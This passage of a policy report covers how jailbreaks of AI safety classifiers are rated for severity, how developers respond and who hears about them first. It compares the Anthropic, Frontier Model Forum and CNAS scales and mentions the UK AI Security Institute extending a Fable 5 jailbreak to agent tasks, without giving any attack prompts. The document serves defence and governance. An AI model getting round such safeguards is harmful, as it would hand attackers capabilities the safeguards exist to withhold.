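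The Forum's four components closely resemble Anthropic's, but each runs from zero to three. Capability gain again matters most and limits the effect of the others. A jailbreak scores three on capability gain if it lets the model perform about as well as it would without safeguards, so the rating would include a comparison like Amazon's test on Mythos. The Forum also says that a jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, and that developers should deal with it through their ordinary policies and security practices.

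A third proposal came out on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the US government itself rate jailbreaks.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How widely does it work? | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
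| How easy is it to use? | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment | Partly under diffusion |
| How easy is it to get? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Does it last through long conversations and agent tasks? | No separate axis | No separate component | Depth |

Depth is a useful addition because an attack often takes many steps, and a jailbreak that works for a single answer may fail when an agent has to carry out a whole operation. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, but needed days to extend it to longer agent tasks.

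Resilient Cyber doubts that any severity score can guide decisions alone. Software security has had the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for nearly two decades, and research found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity was no better than choosing at random. The score leaves out whether anyone is using a flaw and what the affected system does. Jailbreak scores could have the same problem, since a technique is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

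Resilient Cyber also objects to companies maintaining the scale that rates their own models, and suggests that a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards, maintain it instead. OWASP is developing its own scoring system, AIVSS, which covers a broader range of AI weaknesses. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. The objection is still reasonable, and it applies equally to the Frontier Model Forum.

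### Choosing a response

A developer can use several responses at once, since the fastest ones rarely fix the underlying problem.

| Response | Speed | Main cost | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Fast, once someone has found the misuse | An honest customer may lose access | Anyone else can use the technique |
| Wider safety margin | Faster than retraining | More harmless requests blocked | Attacks that still look safe |
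| Retrained classifier | More than two weeks for Fable 5 | Staff time and more false alarms | Variations, and use in relaxed tiers |
| Fallback model | At once, when a classifier blocks a request | Weaker answers | Whatever the substitute will do |
| Full suspension | Hours for Fable 5 | Every user loses the model | Use of other models |

An account ban makes most sense when a developer has caught someone using the technique for harm, even if the attacker isn't highly skilled. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) challenges the assumption that technical sophistication or a wide range of techniques shows how much risk an attacker poses.

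If a serious bypass has no ready fix, the developer could immediately widen the classifier's safety margin, send the blocked requests to a weaker model, and narrow the margin again after retraining the classifier. For a few weeks, many honest users would get worse answers to the blocked requests, but they could still use the original model for everything else.

Full suspension is the only measure in the table that stops every variation of a bypass on that model. It is also by far the most disruptive. The June suspension cut off even people who used Fable 5 for work unrelated to security. A CJS-0 finding would be far from enough to justify suspension, but it could be justified if a jailbreak gave many attackers a severe capability they couldn't get elsewhere and no narrower measure would work in time.

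CNAS suggests restricting the model to users with a verified identity as a step between patching and suspension. A developer has to prepare for this in advance, as Anthropic found in June when it could not check its users' nationality. CNAS also recommends strengthening the systems that attackers are likely to target, which would help even if the technique worked on other companies' models.

Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary mitigations immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. Anthropic has not specified a CJS level at which it would suspend a model, so another dispute like the one in June could still begin over when to do so.

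### Who hears first

The developer has the strongest claim to hear about a bypass first, because it can reproduce the bypass and change the classifier. But a reporter may struggle to find the right channel. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Gleave and his co-authors, says that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for outputs related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyber jailbreaks have had less support. In July 2026, *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")*, a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, noted that ChatGPT's ordinary bug bounty still did not accept jailbreaks.

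Having a channel for reporting a bypass does not guarantee that the developer will fix it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, and has personal contacts at others. Even so, he finds that these developers dispute the severity of his reports, set their own timetables and don't promise to act, so an independent researcher can expect no better treatment.

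A government needs to know early if a bypass could endanger other organisations, since it can warn them and may know about attacks that the developer can't see. Anthropic has promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the appropriate officials, and share the new safeguards so the government can test them. It will also take part in a government clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities. These promises set no deadline and let Anthropic decide which jailbreaks are significant.

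CNAS would give the government a larger role. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry, rate it and authorise any public disclosure. This would have given officials an independent assessment in June, instead of leaving them to choose between Amazon's warning and Anthropic's reassurance. But a researcher might need the government's permission to publish a finding that embarrassed the government or a favoured company. An intelligence agency might also prefer to leave unpatched a jailbreak it could use.

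Other developers should hear about a bypass before the public does, because a technique that Anthropic has blocked may still work on models from OpenAI or Google.

The public can usually wait for the details, though not indefinitely. Researchers who find a software flaw often give the company a deadline, such as 90 days, and then publish the details even if the flaw hasn't been fixed. The deadline gives the company a reason to act, and publication lets outsiders judge its work. A deadline for jailbreaks could be shorter, since a company can add a new classifier to a hosted model without users installing anything. The reporter could then publish the attack's success rate before and after the fix but withhold the prompts, so that others could judge the fix without learning how to repeat the attack.
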